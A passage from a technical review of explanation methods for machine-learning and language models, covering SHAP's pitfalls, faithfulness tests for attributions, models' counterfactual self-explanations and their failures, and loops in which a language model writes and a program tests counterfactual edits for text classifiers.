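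Correlated features are another problem, because SHAP values can then depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. Suppose a model decides on collateral alone, and half the applicants have both collateral and a sufficient income while the other half have neither. The usual way to compute SHAP values fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. For an applicant with neither, it gives income a score of 0 and collateral −1/2, which correctly describes what the model uses. However, it computes these scores by running the model on applicants with collateral and insufficient income, who don't exist in this population. This simple rule still works for them, but a trained network's training data would contain no such applicants, so it could output anything.

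An analyst can avoid the imaginary people by filling in missing features only from applicants who share the known values. The applicant's low income then also reveals that she lacks collateral, so income and collateral now score −1/4 each, although the model never uses income. Raising her income would gain her nothing. This conditional version of SHAP can therefore mislead applicants who treat its scores as advice, though Bilodeau and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to it.

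Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear (nearly interchangeable as numbers), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time, and that ranking two such features amounts to a coin flip. They suggest averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. The three independent researchers checked their work with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, which protects against errors in the derivation but not against definitions that fit practice badly.

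The unrealistic text inputs that Madsen and colleagues object to are a problem for testing attributions as well as for computing them. Instead of deleting the supposedly important words, a gentler test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. But Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this test favours methods that assign high scores. In a ten-word sentence, the test keeps six words on average for a method whose scores average 0.6, but only two for a method whose scores average 0.2. The six words will usually preserve the output better, even if they are the wrong ones.

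Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average over the $m$ words equals a fixed target:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With this correction, all methods keep the same expected number of words. In corrected tests on Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best at picking out words that were enough to preserve the output.

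### When the explained model answers at random

All of this assumes that the explained model gives the same output every time it receives the same input. Language models usually draw their answers at random from a distribution. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which of the guarantees behind Shapley values survive. They look at three:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the full output minus the baseline (Bilodeau and colleagues' completeness).
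- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every group get equal scores.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero.

Their example is a model that reads a list of symptoms and names the likely disease. To turn its answers into numbers, they give the model different subsets of the symptoms and measure how similar each answer is to the one it gives for the full list. The baseline is its answer to a prompt with no symptoms.

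Efficiency fails if the program queries the model again each time the calculation needs a value. In the sum of all the scores, the value for a group such as "fever and cough" is added in one place and subtracted in another, so the two normally cancel. If the model's answer scores 0.80 the first time and 0.74 the second, part of the difference stays in the total.

The symmetry and null player properties hold only conditionally on the observed outputs. For null player, this means that a symptom scores zero if the observed outputs are the same with and without it in every group. But a symptom with no influence on the model's probabilities will still tend to get a non-zero score, because two random answers rarely match. A language model explaining the scores could then invent a medical reason for noise.

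Naudot and colleagues can restore all three guarantees by storing the first answer for each group and reusing it (caching). With ten symptoms, caching also cuts the full calculation from 10,240 queries to 1,024. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the explanation makes the model look less random than it is. Caching also leaves noise in an irrelevant symptom's score, because the prompts with and without that symptom are different groups and still get separate random answers. Averaging several answers per group reduces the noise, but the scores still won't add up exactly if the program draws new answers each time.

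Another method is to leave out one feature at a time, which takes only one query per feature plus one for the full input. Suppose an applicant has both income and collateral, and the lender requires both. Removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the total is 2, although the output can only rise from 0 to 1. This violates efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output. Yet each score correctly gives the effect of losing that one feature, which the applicant's SHAP values do not. The efficiency requirement is part of what makes Shapley values unsuitable for this question.

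### Attributions and rationales as aids to prediction

Readers of a verbalised attribution may still be able to predict a model's behaviour well enough. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared such texts with rationales that models write about their own answers. They used crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which the passage cannot answer. Three small open models answered one question about a passage and then a follow-up about the same passage. GPT-5-mini, acting as the observer, predicted the model's answer to the follow-up, with or without an explanation of the first answer. There were 1,204 pairs of questions.

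To produce the attributions, a program varied parts of the passage and scored each sentence and word by its effect on the answer. A template then introduced the top-scoring text with a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentence". In another version, GPT-4o mini rewrote the selected evidence more fluently. The rationales were either short justifications written after the answer or step-by-step reasoning written before it.

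The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the observer's rate of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and word, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
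| Top evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A measured attribution in a stiff template beat the model's own after-the-fact justification, as long as it quoted a whole sentence. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. The choice of sentence also mattered, since a randomly chosen one added only 4.5 points for Llama.

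I would be cautious about reading this as evidence that attributions reveal how the model works.

In the prompts that Hong and Roth print, the observer sees the two questions and the first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage may therefore help only because the quoted sentence contains the answer to the follow-up. This would also explain why fluent rewriting removed most of the gain, since a rewriter that focuses on the first question drops details needed to answer the second. Step-by-step reasoning can also reveal the answer. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already included the statement that the passage doesn't mention such an office.

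Two further checks support this suspicion. When the observer predicted a model's answers from another model's reasoning, it scored only 0.4 to 5.0 points lower than when it read the model's own reasoning, so most of the gain came from information about the passage and the task. Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each of the three models, with or without explanations in its training data, and this imitator did see the passage. Template attributions now changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, while step-by-step reasoning still added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

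The size of the sentence effect also depends on the observer. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the observer, the top sentence added 3.9 points for Llama instead of 16.9, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9.

A new question about the same passage is an odd test of an attribution, because a high score for a sentence implies only that the answer to the original question would change if the sentence were missing or different. It doesn't indicate how the model will answer a question about another subject.

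### What attributions are good for

The lender's table seems to have been correct, but used to answer a question it was not meant for. The null-player guarantee does help an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race at all. If the model is deterministic, the calculation is exact, and missing features are filled in independently, then a non-zero score for race proves that changing race would change the output for some combination of the other features. A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores race, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

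Some attribution methods start from changes that flip the output. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied language models that decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same item. One of the methods they tested, CERTA, copies values from another record into one of the pair until the decision flips, and repeats this with many records. It scores each feature by how often it was changed in these flips, and separately counts how often changing a given set of features was enough to flip the decision. For the applicant with neither income nor collateral, those counts would show that every approval required changing both features and that changing both was always enough.

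This takes many runs, which is expensive when every run is a call to a language model. Asking the models to score the features costs almost nothing, but across three models and ten datasets, Teofili and colleagues found that these self-reported scores were unstable and corresponded poorly to the changes that flipped decisions. Their method, ELLMER, uses the scores only to decide which changes to try first, and matches the quality of the expensive methods at as little as a tenth of the cost.

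## Models asked for counterfactuals to their own decisions

ELLMER uses a model's own account only as a hint about where to search. Asking the model for a change that would flip its decision, and then testing that one change, takes even less work. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), by Andreas Madsen, Sarath Chandar and Siva Reddy, introduced this kind of self-explanation and a way to check it. The model classifies a text, rewrites it so that the answer should change, and then classifies the rewritten version. The results depended so heavily on the model and the dataset that the researchers advised against trusting such explanations in general. They also saw no reason to trust free-form explanations, which can't be checked the same way.

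Their check establishes validity, which can be easy to achieve. Suppose a model prices a cottage below $1.5 million and someone asks what would raise the price above that. "A 10,000-square-foot mansion" is a valid answer for almost any model, including one whose answer would have changed after a small extension. Only the minimal counterfactual would show the point at which the model's answer changes.

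### Grids small enough to search completely

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues could identify it because their tasks had so few possible inputs:

- Income: does a person of a given age (80 values) and education (24 levels) earn more than $50,000 a year? This gives 1,920 cases.
- House prices: does a house with a given floor area (20 values), number of bedrooms (5), bathrooms (4) and floors (4) cost more than $1.5 million? This gives 1,600 cases.
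- Heart disease: does a patient of a given age (11 values), sex, systolic blood pressure (8) and cholesterol level (11) have the disease? This gives 1,936 cases.

Each model first predicted every case on each grid, so the researchers had its whole decision boundary before they asked for any explanation. When the model later proposed a change, they looked up its earlier prediction for the changed input. The predictions don't have to be right for this test, because a model can describe its own behaviour correctly even when its predictions are wrong.

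To measure how far apart two inputs are, they used Gower's distance, which averages the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of features and $z_k$ the value of feature $k$. Education levels count by rank, and a change of sex counts as 1. The distance is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for opposite corners of the grid. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual $z'$ is then

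$$d(z, z') - d(z, z^{*})$$

where $z^{*}$ is the closest input on which the model really does give the other answer.

In one printed answer, DeepSeek-R1 70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering, had priced a house above $1.5 million. The house had 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors. To bring the price below that limit, the model proposed 2,000 square feet, one bedroom, two bathrooms and two floors. The area changes by 6,000 out of a range of 9,500 (0.63), the bathrooms by two out of three (0.67), the floors by one out of three (0.33) and the bedrooms not at all, so the distance, which is the average of the four, is 0.41. If the model would already have priced the house below the limit at 6,500 square feet with nothing else changed, that smaller change would have a distance of only 0.04, and the proposal would have an excess distance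 of 0.37.

The measure gives a distance of 0.013 for a 500-square-foot change in area and 0.083 for a change of one bathroom, so the closest counterfactual will often change the area alone.

### Too far or not far enough

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The newest two date from April 2025.

The first of two prompts asked the model to revise the data so that "your answer" would have been the other one, and listed the permitted values. The second asked for the smallest change that would do this, explained Gower's distance, and specified that the revision "should fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary". The table gives averages over the seven models.

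| Task | Prompt | Valid | Excess distance of valid answers | Exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 95.6% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.09% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

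With the first prompt, the models nearly always crossed the boundary but went well past it. Every answer from o3 was valid, but its excess distance averaged 0.16 of the grid's span on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. Across all models and tasks, only 2.89% of answers were exactly minimal.

In the house-price task, increasing any feature raises the price, so the largest house on the grid is a safe choice. When o3 had to raise a price above $1.5 million, it chose that house 46% of the time. In the heart-disease task, it chose the maximum or minimum point of the grid in 34% of its answers. The income grid has no such obvious corner because income doesn't rise steadily with age. When Llama 3.3 70B needed a high earner, it often proposed someone between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree.

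Anyone who knows a little about houses or salaries could give these answers without having seen the model. The near-perfect validity is therefore weak evidence that a model can describe its own behaviour.

The second prompt made the edits too small. Average validity on income fell from 97.14% to 36.30%, and o3's validity fell from 100% on every task to 50%, 40% and 32%. The edits that did flip the decision were very close to minimal, but this is partly a selection effect, because a small edit works only on cases already near the boundary, where the minimal edit is also small. Exact matches rose to an average of 14.9%, and no model got above 32% on any task.

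The second failure is worse for the person who asked. A clinician learns almost nothing from hearing that a much healthier patient would have been low-risk. But if the clinician hears that a slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the prediction, when the model would still have predicted heart disease, they now believe something false about the model.

The trade-off doesn't seem to depend on the details of the experiment. With Llama 3.3 70B, none of twenty rewordings of each prompt produced answers that were both valid and minimal, and three other distance measures gave the same pattern. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the models' answers more random, changed little.

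### Why the models miss their own boundaries

To find a minimal counterfactual, a model needs at least a reasonably stable decision boundary, the ability to compare distances, and some way of predicting its own answers. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues checked each of these.

If the model's decision boundary is unstable, an answer could fail by chance, which would make the test unfair. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise this objection against existing faithfulness tests in general. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, however, 91.4% of the invalid answers stayed invalid under all fifty wordings tested, so instability could explain at most about 9% of those failures.

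To test whether the models could compare distances, they gave each one a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest by Gower's measure. The four models without a reasoning stage scored between 58% and 72%, where guessing would score 25%, so poor arithmetic may well have held them back. The three reasoning models scored 98.7%, 99.8% and 100%. Poor arithmetic can't fully explain the failures, though, because o3 got every comparison right and still produced valid minimal edits less than half the time.

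The remaining possible explanation was poor self-prediction. The researchers read thirty randomly chosen reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B on house prices. The model considered several candidates and compared their distances correctly, but never tried to predict its own answer for the revised house. It relied on general knowledge ("More bathrooms usually mean a higher price") and often referred to the boundary as if it belonged to another model that it couldn't examine.

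So they told it to predict itself. A new prompt set out six steps:

1. Propose a revision.
2. Imagine receiving the revised data in a new context, and predict the answer.
3. Check whether that answer differs from the original one.
4. Move the revision closer to the original if it does, and further away if it doesn't.
5. Repeat this for at least five candidates.
6. Choose the closest candidate that worked.

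The prompt also mentioned that an independent copy of the model would judge the result. DeepSeek-R1 70B followed the plan, but its validity only rose from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. Many of its predictions about itself were wrong. In one printed trace, it settled on taking 500 square feet off a 10,000-square-foot house with five bedrooms, because "my internal model" suggested that this would bring the price below $1.5 million. (It also forgot to divide the distances by four, which does not affect which candidate is closest.)

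This third explanation is plausible but has less evidence than the other two. The evidence comes from one model on one task, and a written trace may not reflect everything the model computes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not push a model to learn what it would answer in a separate context, and they leave open whether training could change this. Later researchers have trained models to predict themselves. Alternatively, a program can run the model in place of the second step and send failed proposals back for revision, so the model doesn't need to predict its own answers.

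### Testing inside the same conversation

The researchers might have missed most of these failures if they had asked for the second prediction in the same chat. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had seven open models propose counterfactuals on six datasets, and tested each one both in a fresh context and with the earlier exchange still in place.

In one of their mathematics problems, a man fills a box with jelly beans and sweets. Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that the box weighed 16 pounds. It was then asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 in a fresh context. The counterfactual is invalid because the model did not answer 25. Its validity does not depend on the correct answer.

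The table shows how often some of the models reached the intended answer on other tasks, using the plain prompt.

| Task | Model | Fresh context | Earlier exchange left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Mistral Small 24B | 53% | 99% |
| Income above $50,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 99% |
| Inference between two sentences | Mistral 7B | 58% | 86% |
| Loans, treatments and similar decisions | Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 77% |
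| Sentiment of film reviews | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 54% |

Nearly half of Mistral Small 24B's counterfactuals for its own income predictions were invalid, but testing them in the same chat would have made almost all of them appear valid. For Llama 3.3 70B, testing in the same chat overstates the model's accuracy on one task and understates it on another.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues see this as a flaw in the models' reasoning, since the earlier exchange should not affect the answer to the new question. The mathematics results may have a simpler explanation, since the conversation contains the intended answer and the model can repeat it without solving the problem. Sentiment ratings can fall in the same way if the model repeats its first label.

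### Do larger models do better?

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results on the grids. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which Giannis Kalyvas and colleagues published in September 2026, seems to contradict this. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The flip rate, the share of edited texts on which the model changed its answer, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

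The models judged either whether a film review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. The flip rates for Qwen 2.5 with the basic prompt show where the gains came from.

| Parameters | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| 3 billion | 22% | 55% |
| 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| 14 billion | 81% | 84% |
| 32 billion | 92% | 95% |
| 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

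Most of the improvement occurs among the small models, with almost none between 32 and 72 billion parameters. The four open models in the grid experiment had between 27 and 70 billion, so they all fall in the flat part of the curve. They also flipped their own predictions nearly every time with the first prompt, so the two sets of results hardly conflict if only flip rates are compared.

They differ more in what the tasks demand. In a sample exchange, the model turns a review that calls a film "dull, predictable" into one that calls it "engaging, enjoyable". That edit would flip the output of almost any sentiment classifier. The prompt refers to "the classifier", and nothing in the basic version indicates that this classifier is the model itself. A larger model can therefore succeed where a small one fails because it writes better edits, without either of them predicting its own behaviour.

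Kalyvas and colleagues worked with free text, so they also couldn't test whether an edit was minimal. Instead, they measured how much of the original text survived. Model size correlated much more weakly with this measure (rank correlation 0.32) than with the flip rate (0.87).

Larger models also made a greater share of their edits to words that human annotators had marked as evidence. For Qwen 2.5 on film reviews, that share rose from 30% in the smallest model to 59% in the largest. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. However, the annotators marked what would persuade a person, so the overlap shows only that the edits are plausible.

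In the third set of results, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but their figures for the plain prompt suggest the opposite. In 18 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same developer, the larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often in 12 and the smaller in 5, with one tie.

Making a small model larger clearly helps it write an edit that changes its decision. The results on reviews and sentence pairs don't show that size helps a model find its own decision boundary, and on the grids it did not help.

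### Self-reported feature effects

Models can also state whether each feature raises or lowers their predictions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared such statements with SHAP values. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters estimated the probability that a Polish company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a Hong Kong finance employee's licence would lapse.

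The researchers computed SHAP values for 250 cases per task, which took about 440 model calls per case for the loan data. They labelled a feature's effect positive if the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral in between. In a separate prompt, each model then chose one of the three labels for every feature, sometimes with a short explanation.

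Gemma 2 9B did best, matching the SHAP label for 57.2% of features on average when it also had to explain its choice. Llama 3.2 3B reached 47.2%, Mistral 7B 37.2% and Qwen 2.5 7B 29.4%. Random guessing would give 33%. The mismatches included some of the most important features. For example, higher values of Qwen's top feature for bankruptcy strongly lowered its predictions, but Qwen described the effect as positive.

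AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models react to the names of features, such as "cash" or "profit", rather than to how the models themselves use the numbers. That would match the reasoning traces about house prices, in which models used general knowledge instead of predicting their own behaviour.

The wording of the question may account for some of the disagreement, though. The prompt asks what impact the feature "will have on the classification task", which a model can easily read as being about companies in general. "Positive" is also ambiguous, because higher profits are good for a company but lower its probability of bankruptcy. A model that used the word in its everyday sense would get the sign wrong. The results also concern each feature's overall effect, but a feature that usually raises a prediction can lower it in a particular case.

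### The case for self-explanations

These failures all occurred on questions that required precise answers, such as exactly where a boundary lies or which sign a feature has. Self-explanations do better when they only have to help an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. In the test by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, the explanations from each of the 18 models improved observers' predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The newest of those models date from late 2025, and none of the studies discussed here tested a model released in 2026.

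A model that answers inconsistently is partly unpredictable, so no explanation could have closed the whole gap. The researchers estimated this limit by running two models many times. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the shortfall for both models therefore comes from the explanations rather than from inconsistent answers.

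The comparison with explanations written by other models is the most interesting part, since it bears on privileged access. The advantage of a model's own explanation was consistent but small:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

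The other model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so an observer is helped mostly by a sensible reason for the answer, which any competent model can write. The remaining few points of advantage for a model's own explanation suggest that models can report something about themselves. Reasoning models may get some of this advantage from seeing their own reasoning traces, but the Gemma 3 models have none and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

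This is compatible with the failures on the grids. Because at most two features changed, the observers mainly needed to know which features affected the prediction and in which direction. A model's explanation can correctly identify a patient's age as the deciding feature even if the model cannot give the age at which its prediction would change.

The benefit also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit to 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Misleading explanations of income predictions were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to put their criteria into words and are not hiding a social bias. They add that a model with an incentive to mislead might behave differently.

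Explanations improved steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family, whose smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters, but showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models. The flip rates followed a similar pattern.

The observers in that experiment were language models, which may be a poor guide to how people respond. On yes/no trivia questions, explanations raised the accuracy of Hong and Roth's language-model observers by about 15 to 30 points. The 28 volunteers in the same study, who read explanations by GPT-4, only went from 61.4% to 63.4% correct, a gain of about 14 predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. On the same questions, the language models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

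Explanations helped the volunteers when the explanations stated a criterion that applied directly to the next question. They could also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer who used it to infer GPT-4's answer about police officers abandoned a correct prediction. The volunteers' average confidence in their predictions, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them.

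## Generating a counterfactual, testing it and revising it

A language model that can't predict the explained model's decisions can still usefully suggest changes that might flip them, as long as a program tests each suggestion. The test is necessary even when the explained model is simple. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of writing counterfactuals for a text classifier. Older methods, which use the classifier's internals and replace individual words, were effective at changing the label. Edits by language models read more naturally but often didn't change it. McAleese and Keane recommended combining the two approaches.

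*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model edit a text, tests the edit on the classifier being explained, and has the language model try again if the edit fails. The classifiers are versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by current standards, each trained to label film reviews, news articles or pairs of sentences. Three much larger models, OLMo 2 7B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, write the edits.

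### The loop

For each text, the program works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the original text, note the label, and choose a different label as the target.
2. Ask the language model to edit the text as little as possible so that it gets the target label.
3. Run the classifier on the edited text. If it outputs the target label, return the edit and stop.
4. Otherwise, give the language model the original text, the failed edit, both labels and some feedback, and ask for a new version. Then go back to step 3.
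5. Give up after $K$ revisions.

Wang and colleagues set $K$ to 5, so each text gets up to six attempts. They tried three kinds of feedback. Confidence feedback gives the classifier's label for the edit and its confidence in that label. Attribution feedback lists the words that most influenced the classifier, as scored by SHAP, LIME or one of two methods that work backwards through the network. For written critique, the language model suggests improvements to its own failed edit, then applies them in a second prompt.

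The first two kinds are measurements of the classifier, but the critique is not, because its prompt contains the two texts and the two labels but nothing about how the classifier treated the edit. In the version of the loop that uses the critique, the final edit is verified, but it is grounded only in the classifier's earlier rejections.

One news article reports that the mining company Gold Fields has won an appeal in its fight against a hostile takeover by Harmony Gold. BERT labels it "business", and the target label is "world". The first edit replaces the takeover with "international concerns" and adds worries at the United Nations, but it still names Harmony and still has Gold Fields winning an appeal on Friday. BERT outputs "business" again. The second edit drops Harmony and the date, and describes a debate on the world stage about mining and international stability. BERT now outputs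 "world", so the loop stops.

That edit is valid, but it keeps little of the original story and doesn't show which change mattered. BERT may have responded to the debate or to the loss of the second company's name. A few more runs, each restoring one deleted detail, could narrow this down, but the loop has already ended.

### How often the loop succeeds

Three of the methods that Wang and colleagues used for comparison also rely on language models:

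- FIZLE, which Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, asks for an edit in a single prompt. (It also has a version in which the language model first guesses which words mattered.)
- CGG, or classifier-guided generation, comes from Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*. Its prompt includes a worked example and the quarter of the words with the highest attribution scores.
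- Causal What-Ifs, which Yash Narendra and Niladri Chatterjee published in 2025, has the language model reflect on its own edits and revise them over several rounds, without feedback from the classifier.

The table shows results for BERT on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into four topics, when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits. Similarity measures how close the edited text is in meaning to the original, based on another small model's representations of both, and equals 1 if they match.

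| Method | Labels changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 41.6% | 0.707 |
| CGG | 52.6% | 0.694 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 63.6% | 0.461 |
| iFlip, SHAP words | 86.0% | 0.481 |
| iFlip, confidence | 89.0% | 0.468 |
| iFlip, written critique | 90.0% | 0.527 |

A single attempt at a counterfactual often fails because it leaves too much of the old topic in place. For example, FIZLE turned a report about IBM's record-breaking supercomputer into one about "the tennis giant" IBM and the world's fastest serve, but BERT still classified it as science and technology.

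The loop clearly helps here, but the flip rate means little without the similarity score. A loop with no limit on how much it may change could reach a 100% flip rate by replacing whole articles, for example swapping the mining story for a report about the United Nations, but the results would explain nothing. Every version of iFlip in the table changed the articles more than FIZLE and CGG did. Wang and colleagues found that similarity fell faster after the fourth revision, and suggest stopping after three or four if closeness to the original matters.

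The reported flip rates also count some failures as successes, because they include any change of label, whereas the loop stops only at the target label. In one case, the language model had to edit a sentence about a girl on a scooter so that it contradicted the sentence "The girl is outside". The model moved her indoors, which does create a contradiction, but BERT changed its label from "neutral" to "entailment" (meaning that the second sentence follows from the first). This still counts as a flip. Film reviews have only two labels, so the problem doesn't arise there. For the other tasks, if such cases are at all common, the share of edits that reach the target label must be lower than the reported rate.

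How much the loop contributes depends on the task. With Llama 3.3 70B, film reviews needed an average of 0.01 revisions, so nearly every first edit worked. News articles needed 0.80. The sentence pairs, from Stanford's SNLI collection, needed 2.75 when the language model could edit only the first sentence (the premise) and 2.41 when it could edit only the second (the hypothesis).

When BERT was the explained model, no single kind of feedback changed the label for much more than 60% of premises. The best result with OLMo 2 7B, the smallest of the three language models, was 66.0%, and the best with Llama was 58.0%. When RoBERTa was the explained model, FIZLE's single attempt changed the label for 75.9% of premises, and iFlip's best version changed it for 73.0%.

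### Do the attributions help?

Attribution feedback is meant to base each revision on the classifier's behaviour. To test whether the choice of words mattered, Wang and colleagues also ran the loop with randomly chosen words, the words with the lowest attribution scores, and no feedback. The table gives the flip rates for OLMo 2 7B. The rows for the most and least important words are averages over the four attribution methods.

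| Feedback | Film reviews | News | Premises | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Least important words | 97.2% | 75.7% | 58.1% | 76.5% |
| Most important words | 97.3% | 76.8% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| Confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Random words did better than the average attribution method on news and premises, and on premises they did better than every kind of real feedback. Across sixteen pairs of results (four methods on four tasks), the most important words did better than the least important ones in nine, worse in six and the same in one. The average difference was less than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues nonetheless write that the most important words "consistently" outperform the least important ones.

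So a list of words does seem to help, but mostly not because the words are the right ones. Perhaps any list makes the language model change something it left alone in its previous attempt. The attributions did help in one way that the flip rates don't measure, because targeting the most important words took about 11% fewer edits than targeting the least important ones.

A possible defence is that the attributions were bad. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing the top-scoring words and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. On premises it hardly fell for any method, so the scores gave the language model little useful information. But gradient times input, which did worst on this check with a drop of 0.00, had the highest flip rate of the four methods on premises, at 62.4%. If better attributions led to better edits, we would expect the opposite.

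Nguyen and colleagues had seen something similar with CGG. With hints, their language models replaced 70 to 75% of the highlighted words in sentence pairs, compared with at most 40% without hints, yet the flip rate fell slightly for all three. In one failed attempt, the language model changed "standing" to "stands", which alters the highlighted word but not the meaning of the sentence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the language model may choose poor replacements, or that the words supporting the present label may not be the ones to change to get another. The lender had the second problem too, because an attribution describes the output the model gave, not the one somebody wants.

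Simply testing more candidates did far better. In a second method, which Nguyen and colleagues call classifier-guided validation, the language model writes $n$ edits of the same text (ten for sentence pairs), the program runs the classifier on all of them, and it returns

$$x' = \arg\min_{\hat{x}_i:\, f(\hat{x}_i) = y'} d(\hat{x}_i, x)$$

This is the valid edit that changes the fewest words. With Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate on sentence pairs rose from 45% with a single edit to 84% with this method, and the average number of changed tokens (words or parts of words) fell from 5.3 to 3.7. Adding the highlighted words to this method lowered the flip rate to 73%. The method used no critique or revision, so a program can get much of the benefit of a loop from testing alone.

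### Stopping at the first success

Wang and colleagues also tried continuing the loop after an edit had changed the label, prompting the language model to move the text closer to the original while keeping the new label. Flip rates dropped sharply, for example from 78.4% to 50.7% on news and from 66.0% to 34.0% on premises with confidence feedback.

The language model revised counterfactuals that had already worked, and the revisions made them fail. In one example, it had to write a hypothesis that contradicted a scene of a man making designs in the dirt outside. Its second attempt described a man cleaning a spotless carpet indoors, and BERT output "contradiction". The third attempt brought back the man in the dirt alongside the cleaner, and the label returned to "neutral" and stayed there.

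Wang and colleagues conclude that stopping at the first success is crucial, but the experiment shows only that a program should not discard a valid edit. The program could save each edit that passes, keep revising, and return the one closest to the original, as classifier-guided validation does with its samples. It is less clear whether the extra rounds would be worthwhile. On film reviews, extra rounds made the edited texts less similar to the originals with every kind of feedback, which fits the poor results of models asked for minimal edits that would change their own decisions.

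### When no edit passes

A system that shows people only counterfactuals that pass testing will sometimes have none to show. With BERT as the classifier on the SNLI premises, this would happen in at least a third of cases, whichever single kind of feedback is used. It would happen more often if the edit had to produce the target label rather than any different label.

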